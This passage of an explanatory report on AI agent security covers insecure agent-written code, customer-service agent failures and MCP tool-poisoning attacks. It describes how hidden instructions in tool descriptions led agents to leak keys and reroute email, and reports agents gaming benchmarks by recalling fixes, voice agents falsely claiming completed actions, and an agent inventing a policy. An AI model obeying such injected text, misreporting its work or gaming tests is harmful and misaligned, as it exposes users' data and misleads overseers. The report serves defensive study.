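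Zhao and colleagues used existing software instead. Their benchmark, SusVibes, contains 186 features from real Python projects. A human programmer had originally written each feature with a security flaw that was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again. The research harness SWE-agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 11.8%. Telling the agent which type of flaw to avoid raised the secure share to only 15.1% and slightly reduced the share that worked.

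Newer models do better. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes to 200 tasks, and the firm has used it to test new agents throughout 2026. The firm tells the agents to follow good security practice but not which flaw to look for.

| Agent and model | Tested | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2026 | 55.3% | 7.8% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
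| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | By September 2026 | 73.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% |

Endor Labs sells code-security software, so it benefits from alarming results. It has also had to correct its results for cheating. The tasks come from public projects, so a model may remember the published fix from its training. Compagna found in *Recall not reasoning* (2026) that some agents recalled fixes this way and others found them in files left in the workspace. Without the correction, Opus 5 would have scored 46.4% for secure code, ahead of Fable 5.1.

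Wu and colleagues' benchmark, published in October 2026, is broader, and models score lower on it. It starts from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each vulnerability is the basis for three separate tasks, in which an agent writes a single function, a whole file and a large part of the program. The instructions never mention security. Six current models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. No model got all three versions right for more than 12% of the vulnerabilities, so a model that writes a function safely may still introduce the vulnerability when it writes the whole file. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max helped write the benchmark and was also tested on it, but that model ranked in the middle.

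These figures show that working code is weak evidence of secure code. Even with Fable 5.1, about 57% of the working solutions in Endor Labs' test failed the security tests. The figures don't mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is insecure, because the researchers built the tasks around known flaws, and Wu and colleagues favoured the harder ones. They also can't show that agents are worse than people, because the original programmers had got every SusVibes task wrong at first.

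### Can human reviewers keep up?

The usual answer to these risks is that someone will review the code before release. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied code review at a mid-sized software company, where the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

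The company approached its target after ten months. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

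Reviewers still scrutinized AI-written changes, which received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The problem was the number of changes. These figures come from one company with unlimited AI budgets and strong pressure to use the tools, so review may have changed less elsewhere.

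Other studies suggest that the decline extends beyond this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026 human comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the rest. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Reviewing AI-written code may also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

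Even a careful reviewer can easily overlook a missing check, because there is no faulty line to notice. In the Home Assistant example, the reviewer would have to know that static files skip the login check, and the code that controls this is in a different file.

### What a revert rate cannot show

He and colleagues also found that the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next one or two weeks. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects and incidents.

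A revert rate shows even less about security. Teams usually revert a change because they notice something has broken, but a security flaw can leave everything working for ordinary users. If a change left an error log unprotected, nobody would have a reason to undo it until someone discovered that outsiders could read the log, which may take far longer than two weeks. When a team does find a flaw, it often writes a fix and keeps the feature, which wouldn't count as a revert. Zhao and colleagues started from more than 20,000 such fixes when they built SusVibes.

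A flat rate can also hide a growing number of problems. If a company makes three times as many changes and the same share are faulty, it has three times as many faulty changes. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, but the total number of pull requests rose faster. To learn whether AI had made its product less secure, the company would have to trace each security flaw back to the change that introduced it.

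### What scanners can and cannot catch

A static scanner searches code for signs of a flaw without running it. Vero and colleagues did not use scanners to grade their benchmark because scanners raise false alarms, miss real flaws and fail to detect some types of flaw at all. Their accuracy also varies between programming languages. Scanners should work better for secrets, since many keys have a recognisable format. But a scanner cannot identify a particular log as private unless someone has written down that it should be.

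AI reviewers can consider more context than a scanner that looks for fixed patterns, but He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate them. If the reviewer runs on the same model that wrote the code, it may overlook the same flaws.

Companies could instead attack the running program before release, as the benchmarks do. An automated test could request the error log without logging in, or upload an archive that tries to write outside its folder. Such tests work however the agent wrote the code, but they catch only attacks that someone has thought of. He and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. Changes to logins, payments or the handling of uploaded files should always be reviewed by a person.

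## What can go wrong when an agent serves customers?

A customer-service agent usually has fewer tools than a coding agent, but anyone can talk to it. To attack a coding agent, an outsider normally has to plant text somewhere and wait for the agent to read it. An attacker can type directly into the chat window on a shop's website, and so can an AI agent that a customer has sent. A customer-service agent's mistakes often cost customers money or expose their data, whereas a coding agent mostly damages the systems of the company that runs it.

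An agent that only answers questions can mislead a customer. One that also acts on accounts can refund the wrong person, show a customer someone else's order or give a stranger control of an account.

A company may not notice that it has given an agent the power to act. Many chatbots offer to email the customer a copy of the conversation. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) points out that sending an email is an action that needs its own check. He describes how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire forged a customer's email address and got a chatbot to send a phishing message from the company's mailbox. De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards from a few weekends of testing customer-service chatbots.

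### False statements and who pays for them

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the reduction could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay.

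In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's misleading answer to a customer as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care and had negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The duty arose from their commercial relationship, because a company must take reasonable care to give its customers accurate information.

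Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

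The decision has limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it does not come from a court, and Hedley (2024) calls its analysis superficial in a post to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Barry Sookman (2024) sees the decision as a small step from earlier law, which already held people liable for their pre-programmed tools. The decision also leaves open whether a company could protect itself with a disclaimer. Air Canada said its terms excluded liability but never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

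Even so, the tribunal's reasoning should apply to language models. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the decision cannot have depended on the technology.

Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed a real policy, but an agent can also invent one. In April 2025, the AI support agent for the code editor Cursor told users that a subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such rule and had to correct the answer publicly. A customer can't easily check an invented rule, because no page exists to compare it with. Errors in the company's favour are also harder for the company to notice, because a customer who is wrongly told that no refund is available may give up without complaining.

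### Persuading an agent to hand over an account

Fraudsters have long phoned support staff and pretended to be customers, a method known as social engineering. A language model faces the same problem but has less information for spotting a false claim, because it receives every claim as text.

In late May 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts, including those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, the attackers used a VPN to appear to be near the victim, started a password reset, and asked the assistant to link an email address they controlled to the account. The assistant sent a confirmation code to that address, then a password reset link. Meta notified at least 20,225 people, according to *this week in security*.

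Accounts of the cause differ. The Decoder calls it a confused deputy attack and a form of prompt injection. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the assistant worked as intended. Meta attributes the failure to a bug in separate code, which didn't check that the email address the person gave matched the one on the account. If Meta is right, even a model that could detect every trick might still have sent the link, but under either account, ordinary code should have blocked the request.

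The two sources also disagree about two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The Decoder reports that the attackers bypassed it, but Meta says they could log in only to accounts without it. Meta's letter is a first-hand account, though Meta has an obvious interest in how people see the incident. Meta describes its count of 37 victims in Nebraska as an upper bound, because some of the people who reset a password may have been the real owners.

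An agent can disclose customer records without handing over an account. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* describes a replica of a customer-service agent used by the consultancy McKinsey. The security firm Zenity built the replica in 2025 and connected it to a test copy of Salesforce, which stores customer records. According to SC Media, the researchers sent the agent a series of emails and it replied with sensitive records, without any employee taking part. Sharbat, one of the researchers, said such agents often have filters on their inputs and outputs but none between the model and its tools.

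Some companies rely on written instructions to prevent this. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a benchmark of business tasks, gave some agents a list of requests to decline. The list covered private information about other customers, internal operational data such as handling times, and confidential company knowledge such as the criteria for judging sales leads.

In most of these cases, the operator can keep the information out of the agent's reach instead of relying on the model to follow instructions. For example, an agent that serves the public rarely needs the criteria for judging sales leads. But some information, such as a fraud warning on an account, is necessary for the agent's work and must not be repeated to the customer. A written instruction may be the only way to protect it, and the operator should expect that instruction to fail sometimes.

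### The systems behind the chat

An outsider can also attack an agent through a web form that the agent doesn't answer. In September 2025, the firm Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) explains that an attacker could put instructions into a form for sales enquiries. The text would stay in the company's records until an employee used Agentforce for normal work, and the agent would then follow the instructions.

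The agent could send the stolen data out because Salesforce allowed connections to a list of trusted web addresses, including an expired one that an attacker could buy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September Salesforce had taken back the expired address and blocked output to untrusted ones. This fix closes the route the data took, but it doesn't stop an agent from following instructions written in a form.

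In another case, attackers stole data by using an agent's access to other systems, without needing to communicate with the agent. Many companies have Drift, a chatbot made by Salesloft, on their websites. Drift connects to a company's other systems with access tokens, which let one program into another without a password. MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that attackers were inside Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from the Salesforce systems of Drift's customers. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

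Testing the chatbot's answers would not have revealed this risk. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the stolen tokens were genuine, so the attack did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce. A chatbot normally needs one customer's record at a time, but these tokens let attackers copy large amounts of data. Tokens with narrower permissions would have reduced the loss, as they would have when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database.

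The theft may also make other support agents easier to fool. Some affected companies believe the attackers wanted contact details and support records for later attacks. Someone who knows a customer's last complaint can sound like that customer, so a support agent shouldn't treat that knowledge as proof of identity.

### Testing whether an agent follows the rules

Even when customers are honest, an agent has to apply the company's policy correctly. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a now common way to test this. A language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database of orders or flights. When the conversation ends, the test compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent told the customer everything required.

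In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items from the same order. If the shop allows either the return or the exchange, but not both, the customer prefers whichever saves more money. The agent passes if it tells the customer both possible savings, $54.04 and $41.64, and the bottle's return is the only change to the database.

It is much harder to pass this check with a polite but useless conversation than to pass a test that grades the wording. But the check misses some violations. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by returning the item without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass.

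A company also needs to know whether the agent will get the same request right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore defined pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. So for more than half of the tasks, at least one of eight customers with the same request would get the wrong result.

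Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@8 is almost 100%. Pass@k makes sense for code, where a developer can test several versions and keep one that works, but a customer gets only one attempt.

The 43% also depends on every task being equally hard. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. The model must therefore have completed some requests nearly every time and failed others nearly every time. An operator can find the requests that keep failing and send them to staff.

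Scores have since risen, but they vary a lot between tests. The later scores come from *τ³-Bench* and *τ-voice*, both from Sierra, the company that created the earlier benchmark and also builds customer-service agents.

| Test | Model | Tasks completed on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, text | GPT-4o, 2024 | About 61% |
| Airline, text | GPT-4o, 2024 | About 35% |
| Retail, airline and telecom, text | Best reasoning models, as of spring 2026 | About 85% |
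| Banking, text | GPT-5.2, March 2026 | About 25% |
| Retail, airline and telecom, voice | OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.0, August 2025 | 30% |
| Retail, airline and telecom, voice | xAI's grok-voice-think-fast-1.0, April 2026 | 67% |

The banking test is harder because the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. When a customer disputes a transaction, for example, the agent may need to find the right policy, freeze the card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. Searching is only part of the difficulty, because the success rate rose to just 40% when Sierra gave the agent exactly the documents it needed. OpenAI has released stronger models since then, so the best score today is probably higher.

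Agents also do worse when the customer has to carry out some of the steps. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) gives tools to both the agent and a simulated telecom customer, much like a support worker talking someone through changing a phone's settings. Agents performed significantly worse in this setup than when they worked without a user.

Small differences between scores may not be meaningful. Sierra has corrected tasks in the older tests after outside audits found some of the expected answers were wrong. In December 2025, Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's demonstration file contained examples from the test.

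### What voice adds

An agent that talks on the phone has to hear the customer correctly before it can help. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) ran 278 of the retail, airline and telecom tasks as simulated calls. With background noise, varied accents and interruptions, three commercial voice agents completed 26% to 38% of the tasks, compared with 85% for GPT-5 in text. Voice agents have improved quickly, as the 67% in the table shows, but even that agent failed in about a third of calls.

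Confirming the caller's identity was the main obstacle. The agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out, and they couldn't do anything else until the check succeeded. In the retail tasks, adding accents alone cut the success rate of xAI's agent from 48% to 30% but barely affected Google's. Ray and colleagues used synthetic voices, so they treat the accent results as indicative. If real calls are similar, a company could lock out some customers because of how they speak.

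The agents sometimes claimed to have done things they hadn't. One told a caller "I've updated your shipping address" without using any tool. Someone in a text chat might notice that no confirmation had appeared, but a caller would probably hang up satisfied and find out only when the parcel went to the old address.

Callers also can't read a proposed change before agreeing to it. Chat customers can check the order number and amount against their own records, but callers hear the details once, perhaps over traffic noise, and a misheard "yes" can cancel the wrong booking. A recording helps settle the dispute only after the agent has acted. The company could text the details and wait for a reply, but this lengthens the call and excludes people calling from a landline.

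Voices are also easy to fake. The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump* describes a test in which an AI agent from the security firm Codewall used synthetic speech to talk to a recruitment company's voice agent. When it claimed to be Donald Trump, the voice agent called it "Mr. President" and didn't question the claim. Codewall says the voice agent's other restrictions held, but nobody has independently verified its account. Believing a false name does little harm if the name doesn't give the caller access to anything, but it would be much more dangerous for a bank's voice agent that relied on what callers said about themselves. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, has controls specifically for voice.

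### Controls and what they cost

The most important control is to keep identity checks outside the model, as with the shop's refund tool. If the website's login code decides which account the agent's tools can access, a customer can't get into someone else's account by lying to the agent about who they are.

It works less well for people who can't log in. For password resets, The Decoder suggests sending a confirmation to the original email address or to a device the company has already verified, but many people who need account recovery have lost access to those. Other proofs of identity can fail too. The Instagram attackers reportedly got past an automated identity check by turning victims' public photos into realistic video selfies. A company could instead notify the old address and wait a few days before changing it, so the real owner has time to object, but honest customers would stay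 locked out meanwhile.

Limits on transaction amounts protect the company's money. τ-bench splits its rules between code and the model. Its airline tools reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out how many bags the customer should pay for. If a company moves more rules into code, someone has to update the code whenever the policy changes, and the code can't make a sensible exception for an unusual case. A low limit also sends more customers to a queue. Limits on amounts would not have helped the Instagram users, because a stolen account or a leaked home address has no transaction value for the code to check.

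A company can reduce false statements by having the agent look up the current policy and base its answer on that, but this isn't enough by itself. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct page and still contradicted it, and the agents in Sierra's banking test failed most tasks even when given the right documents. For questions about money or legal rights, it would be safer to show the customer the relevant passage word for word, with the agent's explanation underneath. Cursor's agent could not have shown a passage for a rule that didn't exist. However, customers would have more to read, and the agent would have to turn away questions the policy doesn't cover. An outdated document would also still produce an outdated answer, which customers would see in the company's own wording.

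Handing difficult cases to staff is the most flexible control and usually the most expensive. The company saves little money if the agent does this too often, but customers can't get the help they need if it does so too rarely. Instagram users whose accounts were hijacked said they couldn't reach a human through the normal support channels, and disputes went to a manual review that reportedly took days. By then the hijackers had often resold the account. A company that lets an agent change accounts within minutes should be able to freeze an account just as quickly.

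Staff can also be fooled, especially if they trust what the agent passes on. If a caller persuades the agent that they are the account holder, the agent may write "identity confirmed" in its summary, and the employee who takes over the case may not check again. The employee's screen should therefore show which checks the company's code has completed, separately from anything the caller or the agent has claimed.

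## How does a tool-connection protocol create new ways to attack an agent?

A shop that writes its own refund tool decides what the tool does and how to describe it to the model. If the shop connects its agent to someone else's tool through MCP, the tool's owner decides both and can often change them later. Developers like MCP because it saves them from writing a separate connector for every pairing of agent and service. But each connection lets an outside party put text into the model's input, and some let that party run code on the operator's machine.

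The tools have also become more powerful. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something in the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

### How MCP works

In MCP, the host is the application the user runs, such as a coding agent, and it includes the harness. A server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's computer or elsewhere on the internet. The host creates a client for each server to handle the messages between them. An agent that sends email through MCP works as follows:

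1. The host starts the server on the user's computer or contacts it over the internet.
2. The client asks the server which tools it offers. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which lists the values the tool needs.
3. The host puts the names, descriptions and schemas into the model's context, which is all the text the model receives.
4. The user asks the agent to email a colleague. The model chooses the sending tool and fills in the recipient, subject and message.
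5. The harness applies its approval rules, and the client sends the call to the server.
6. The server runs its own code and returns a result, which the host adds to the context.

The server's text enters the context at steps 3 and 6. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, note that MCP doesn't limit a description's length or content. They inspected the code of 11 agent frameworks (ready-made software for building harnesses) and found that none checked descriptions before passing them to the model.

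In a hand-written integration, the developer writes both the tool's code and its description, and they change only when the developer releases a new version. An outsider can still plant instructions in the data the tool returns, such as an email or a web form, but can't rewrite the description. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), attacks through tool descriptions have no equivalent in traditional software. A model uses a tool's description to decide what to do, whereas an ordinary program never reads the documentation of the functions it calls.

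### Instructions hidden in a tool's description

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) named this attack tool poisoning and demonstrated it on Cursor. The researchers connected Cursor to a server with a tool that appeared to add two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read two files and copy their contents into an extra field of the request. One file held credentials for other MCP servers, and the other held a private key for logging in to remote computers. When the agent used the tool to add numbers, it read both files and sent their contents to the server.

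Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog showed only a simplified summary. Even the extended view left out the key, so the user could not have found it by reading carefully.

An agent can follow a poisoned tool description without ever calling the poisoned tool. The description enters the agent's context when the server connects, so a rule in it can affect how the agent uses other tools. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fake security tool whose description requires the agent to read a private key before any file operation. When the user later asks for a new file, the agent first reads the key with an ordinary file tool. Strict limits on the fake tool would not prevent this, because the agent already has permission to use the file tool.

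### How one server can influence another's tools

A host usually puts the descriptions from all its servers into the same context, so one server's text can change how the agent uses another server's tools. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and a malicious server that offered the adding tool. The adding tool's description contained a false rule that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

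The agent never mentioned the change to the user. The log would have shown only calls to the trusted email tool, so anyone checking it would have had to read the recipient field to notice the theft.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) describes a similar demonstration in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). Researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation, then replaced it after the second use with one that led the agent to expose the user's messages.

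Attackers can also give their tool the same name as a trusted one, and the host may call the wrong tool. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, the framework Pydantic AI would not load two tools with the same name. This stopped 14 of their 45 attacks before they reached a model, though the researchers consider it a side effect rather than a deliberate defence.

### Tools that change after approval

Some hosts ask the user to approve a server before its first use, but the server can send a different description later. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. The NSA reports that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without a new approval. The settings that control which program a host starts can change too. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 flaw in which agents in code editors kept trusting an approved configuration after someone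 had changed the program it started.

A host can detect an altered description by storing a fingerprint of the approved text and checking it before each use, as Invariant Labs recommends. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli inspected compared descriptions in this way. A fingerprint also doesn't help if the server keeps its description and changes its behaviour. Rostamzadeh and colleagues model this as a server that answers honestly until a chosen call number, N. If r(t) is the honest result of call t, the server returns

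r(t) when t < N, and A(r(t)) when t ≥ N

where A is whatever alteration the attacker wants. If N is 50, someone who tests the server with 20 calls before approving it will find nothing wrong.

The researchers tried nine versions of this attack on agents that handled code repositories, financial analysis, web browsing and navigation, and succeeded 69.5% of the time on average. A monitor that compared each server's answers with its earlier behaviour reduced this to 42.7%. In some attacks, the server returned false information, such as real figures for a different company. An agent with no other source for the figures could hardly detect this, so a better model might not have done better.

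### Misuse of access tokens

A server that works with someone's email or code needs permission to use the account, usually in the form of an access token. Many MCP servers use bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The NSA notes that MCP makes authorisation optional and doesn't require tokens to expire. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers, about 41% of which had no authentication.

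Even when a token is well protected, a malicious tool can trick the agent into misusing it, which is known as the confused deputy problem. The NSA gives the example of the MCP server for GitHub, which users allowed to access all their repositories, private and public. Such a tool could use the agent to read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. GitHub would receive a valid token and two requests that the user had permission to make.

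A server might also forward a token to another service without checking that the token is meant for that use. The other service then can't tell which program is acting, so it can't give the server fewer permissions than the user. MCP's security guidance forbids this practice, known as token passthrough, but the NSA warns that the specification leaves many details of token handling open.

### How often models follow malicious tools

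In 2025, Wang and colleagues ran the first large test of tool poisoning, using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and 1,348 test cases. Each case added a poisoned tool to the genuine ones and gave the model a harmless request. The attack succeeded if the model called a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted.

The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model set-ups, with the highest rate, 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model explicitly refused fewer than 3% of the attacks. The most effective attacks changed one detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. More capable models were often easier to trick. For example, turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate against the small model Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%.

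More recent tests show that a capable model can also be hard to trick. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attacks against 18 models in 12 set-ups. The agents had genuine tools for files and web requests, and the researchers planted a secret in a file the agents could read. The attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time overall, but the rates for individual models varied widely:

| Model | Attack success rate |
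|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks much better than its older ones, but the success rate against Mistral's large model rose from 21.6% to 43.7% between versions. The framework usually mattered less than the model, and nine of the 12 set-ups had overall success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%.

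The two studies can't show how much models have improved since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.9% in the earlier test and 3.6% in the later one, so differences between the tests may account for much of the change. The figure for Claude Fable 5 leaves out requests that its provider's content filter blocked before the model answered. Counting all of these as successful attacks would make the figure 13.5%, although blocking them seems closer to a successful defence.

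Shaikh and Montaruli confirmed that the secret reached the attacker's server in only 12% of the successful attacks. The figure is low partly because the test used a dummy tool, which only recorded the harmful call, in about half of the successful attacks. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model described the instructions as a prompt injection and then followed them, so operators can't treat a model's written warning as proof that it refused.

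Scanning descriptions for suspicious wording offers limited protection. A simple scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli built rejected 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly rejected 7.2% of harmless descriptions. Attackers can also change the wording. Instructions in Chinese or German that claimed to be compliance rules succeeded 66% of the time.

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models against a broader set of attacks and found much higher success rates. Attacks succeeded 44.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7, the most resistant model, and 67.5% of the time against GPT-5.5, compared with 12.4% in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. COPEX includes harmful user requests and network attacks, and it counts some attacks as successful if the agent merely accepts false information. But attacks through servers and tools alone still succeeded against GPT-5.5 61.8% of the time.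 A low attack success rate in one test is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist malicious servers in general.

One of the network attacks in COPEX worked against every model. It redirected the client to a different server without changing the model's input, so no model could resist it.

### The postmark-mcp package

A malicious server can also do harm through its own code. Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025, a developer copied Postmark's MCP server, published it on npm as postmark-mcp, and then added a line that secretly sent a copy of every email to an address he controlled. The security firm Koi, which discovered it, calls it the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark says it had no involvement and had not published its own server on npm.

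An agent using the package could choose the right tool and the right recipient and still leak the email. The server would confirm that it had sent the message, but the model would never see the extra recipient. Tests of whether models follow poisoned descriptions do not measure this risk.

Estimates of the damage are uncertain. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week and assumes 20% were in active use, which would be about 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the developer would have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails daily. But The Hacker News (2025) counts only 1,643 downloads in total, and nobody knows how many led to regular use.

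Koi says the package had become part of developers' daily work over 15 clean versions. But The Hacker News reports that the developer first uploaded it on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If those dates are right, the clean versions covered only about two days. Users probably trusted Postmark's name more than the package's record, so checking who had published it would have protected them better than waiting to see how it behaved.

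The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but copies already on users' computers kept working. Affected organisations had to uninstall it and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

Servers that aren't malicious can also have flaws. *The Model Context Problem* reports that in January 2026 Anthropic fixed three flaws in its own MCP server for Git. An attacker could combine the flaws to run code just by planting instructions in a project's README file that the agent would read.

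### Servers that run on the user's computer

A host starts a local MCP server by running a command, usually taken from a configuration file. The two programs then exchange messages through the server's standard input and output (STDIO). *Detecting Shadow AI* quotes the documentation's warning that a local server "runs with your user account permissions". A malicious server can therefore open the user's files without tricking the model, even if the only tool it offers adds two numbers.

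Running a server elsewhere doesn't always prevent this. *MCPSecBench* (2025) includes a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects hosts to remote servers. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer. The NSA describes another flaw, in a tool for testing MCP servers, that let attackers run code. The makers of both programs have since fixed the flaws.

### The OX Security dispute

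In April 2026, the firm OX Security claimed that the way MCP starts local servers was itself a critical flaw. Its researchers had been examining GPT Researcher, a program that let users add an MCP server by entering the command to start it. The computer hosting GPT Researcher would run any command a user entered. If the command failed to start an MCP server, the user saw an error, but only after the command had run.

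The researchers traced the behaviour to Anthropic's official MCP software, which many other projects use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports OX's estimate that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable, including more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers ran commands on six companies' live services and helped fix many projects.

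Anthropic called this "expected behavior" and told OX that it was not a valid vulnerability because a user had to approve the change to the configuration file. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO, but left developers responsible for securing their own code. OX replied that Anthropic should make the protocol safer, because it could not expect tens of thousands of developers to all discover the problem themselves.

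The strength of Anthropic's reply depends on who supplies the command. On a personal computer, users choose which server to install and want MCP to start it. The only way to check whether a command starts a working MCP server is to run it, so a host can't easily report an error without running the command first. Anthropic's reply is reasonable here, although users may not understand the command they approve.

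On a public website, the person who enters the command may be a stranger who doesn't own the computer that runs it, so their approval doesn't protect the computer. The website's developer has to stop visitors from choosing the command, for example by offering a fixed list of servers. Removing suspicious characters from the command would not be enough, because a command without them can still start a harmful program.

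OX's larger numbers are therefore easy to misread. A system that uses Anthropic's MCP software is open to this attack only if an outsider can supply or change the command, and download counts don't measure how often that is possible.

OX still has a good argument for safer defaults. Anthropic's software could accept only a short list of programs unless a developer turned the check off. This would protect some developers who had never considered the problem, but it would break some existing servers. It also would not stop every attack, because many local servers start through Python, and allowing Python is as risky here as in a coding agent's approval rules.

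Shaikh and Montaruli had a similar experience when they sent five reports of poisoned tool descriptions to four vendors, who rejected all five. In practice, checking a server is currently up to whoever connects it to an agent.

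## Where can an operator control an agent that uses outside tools?

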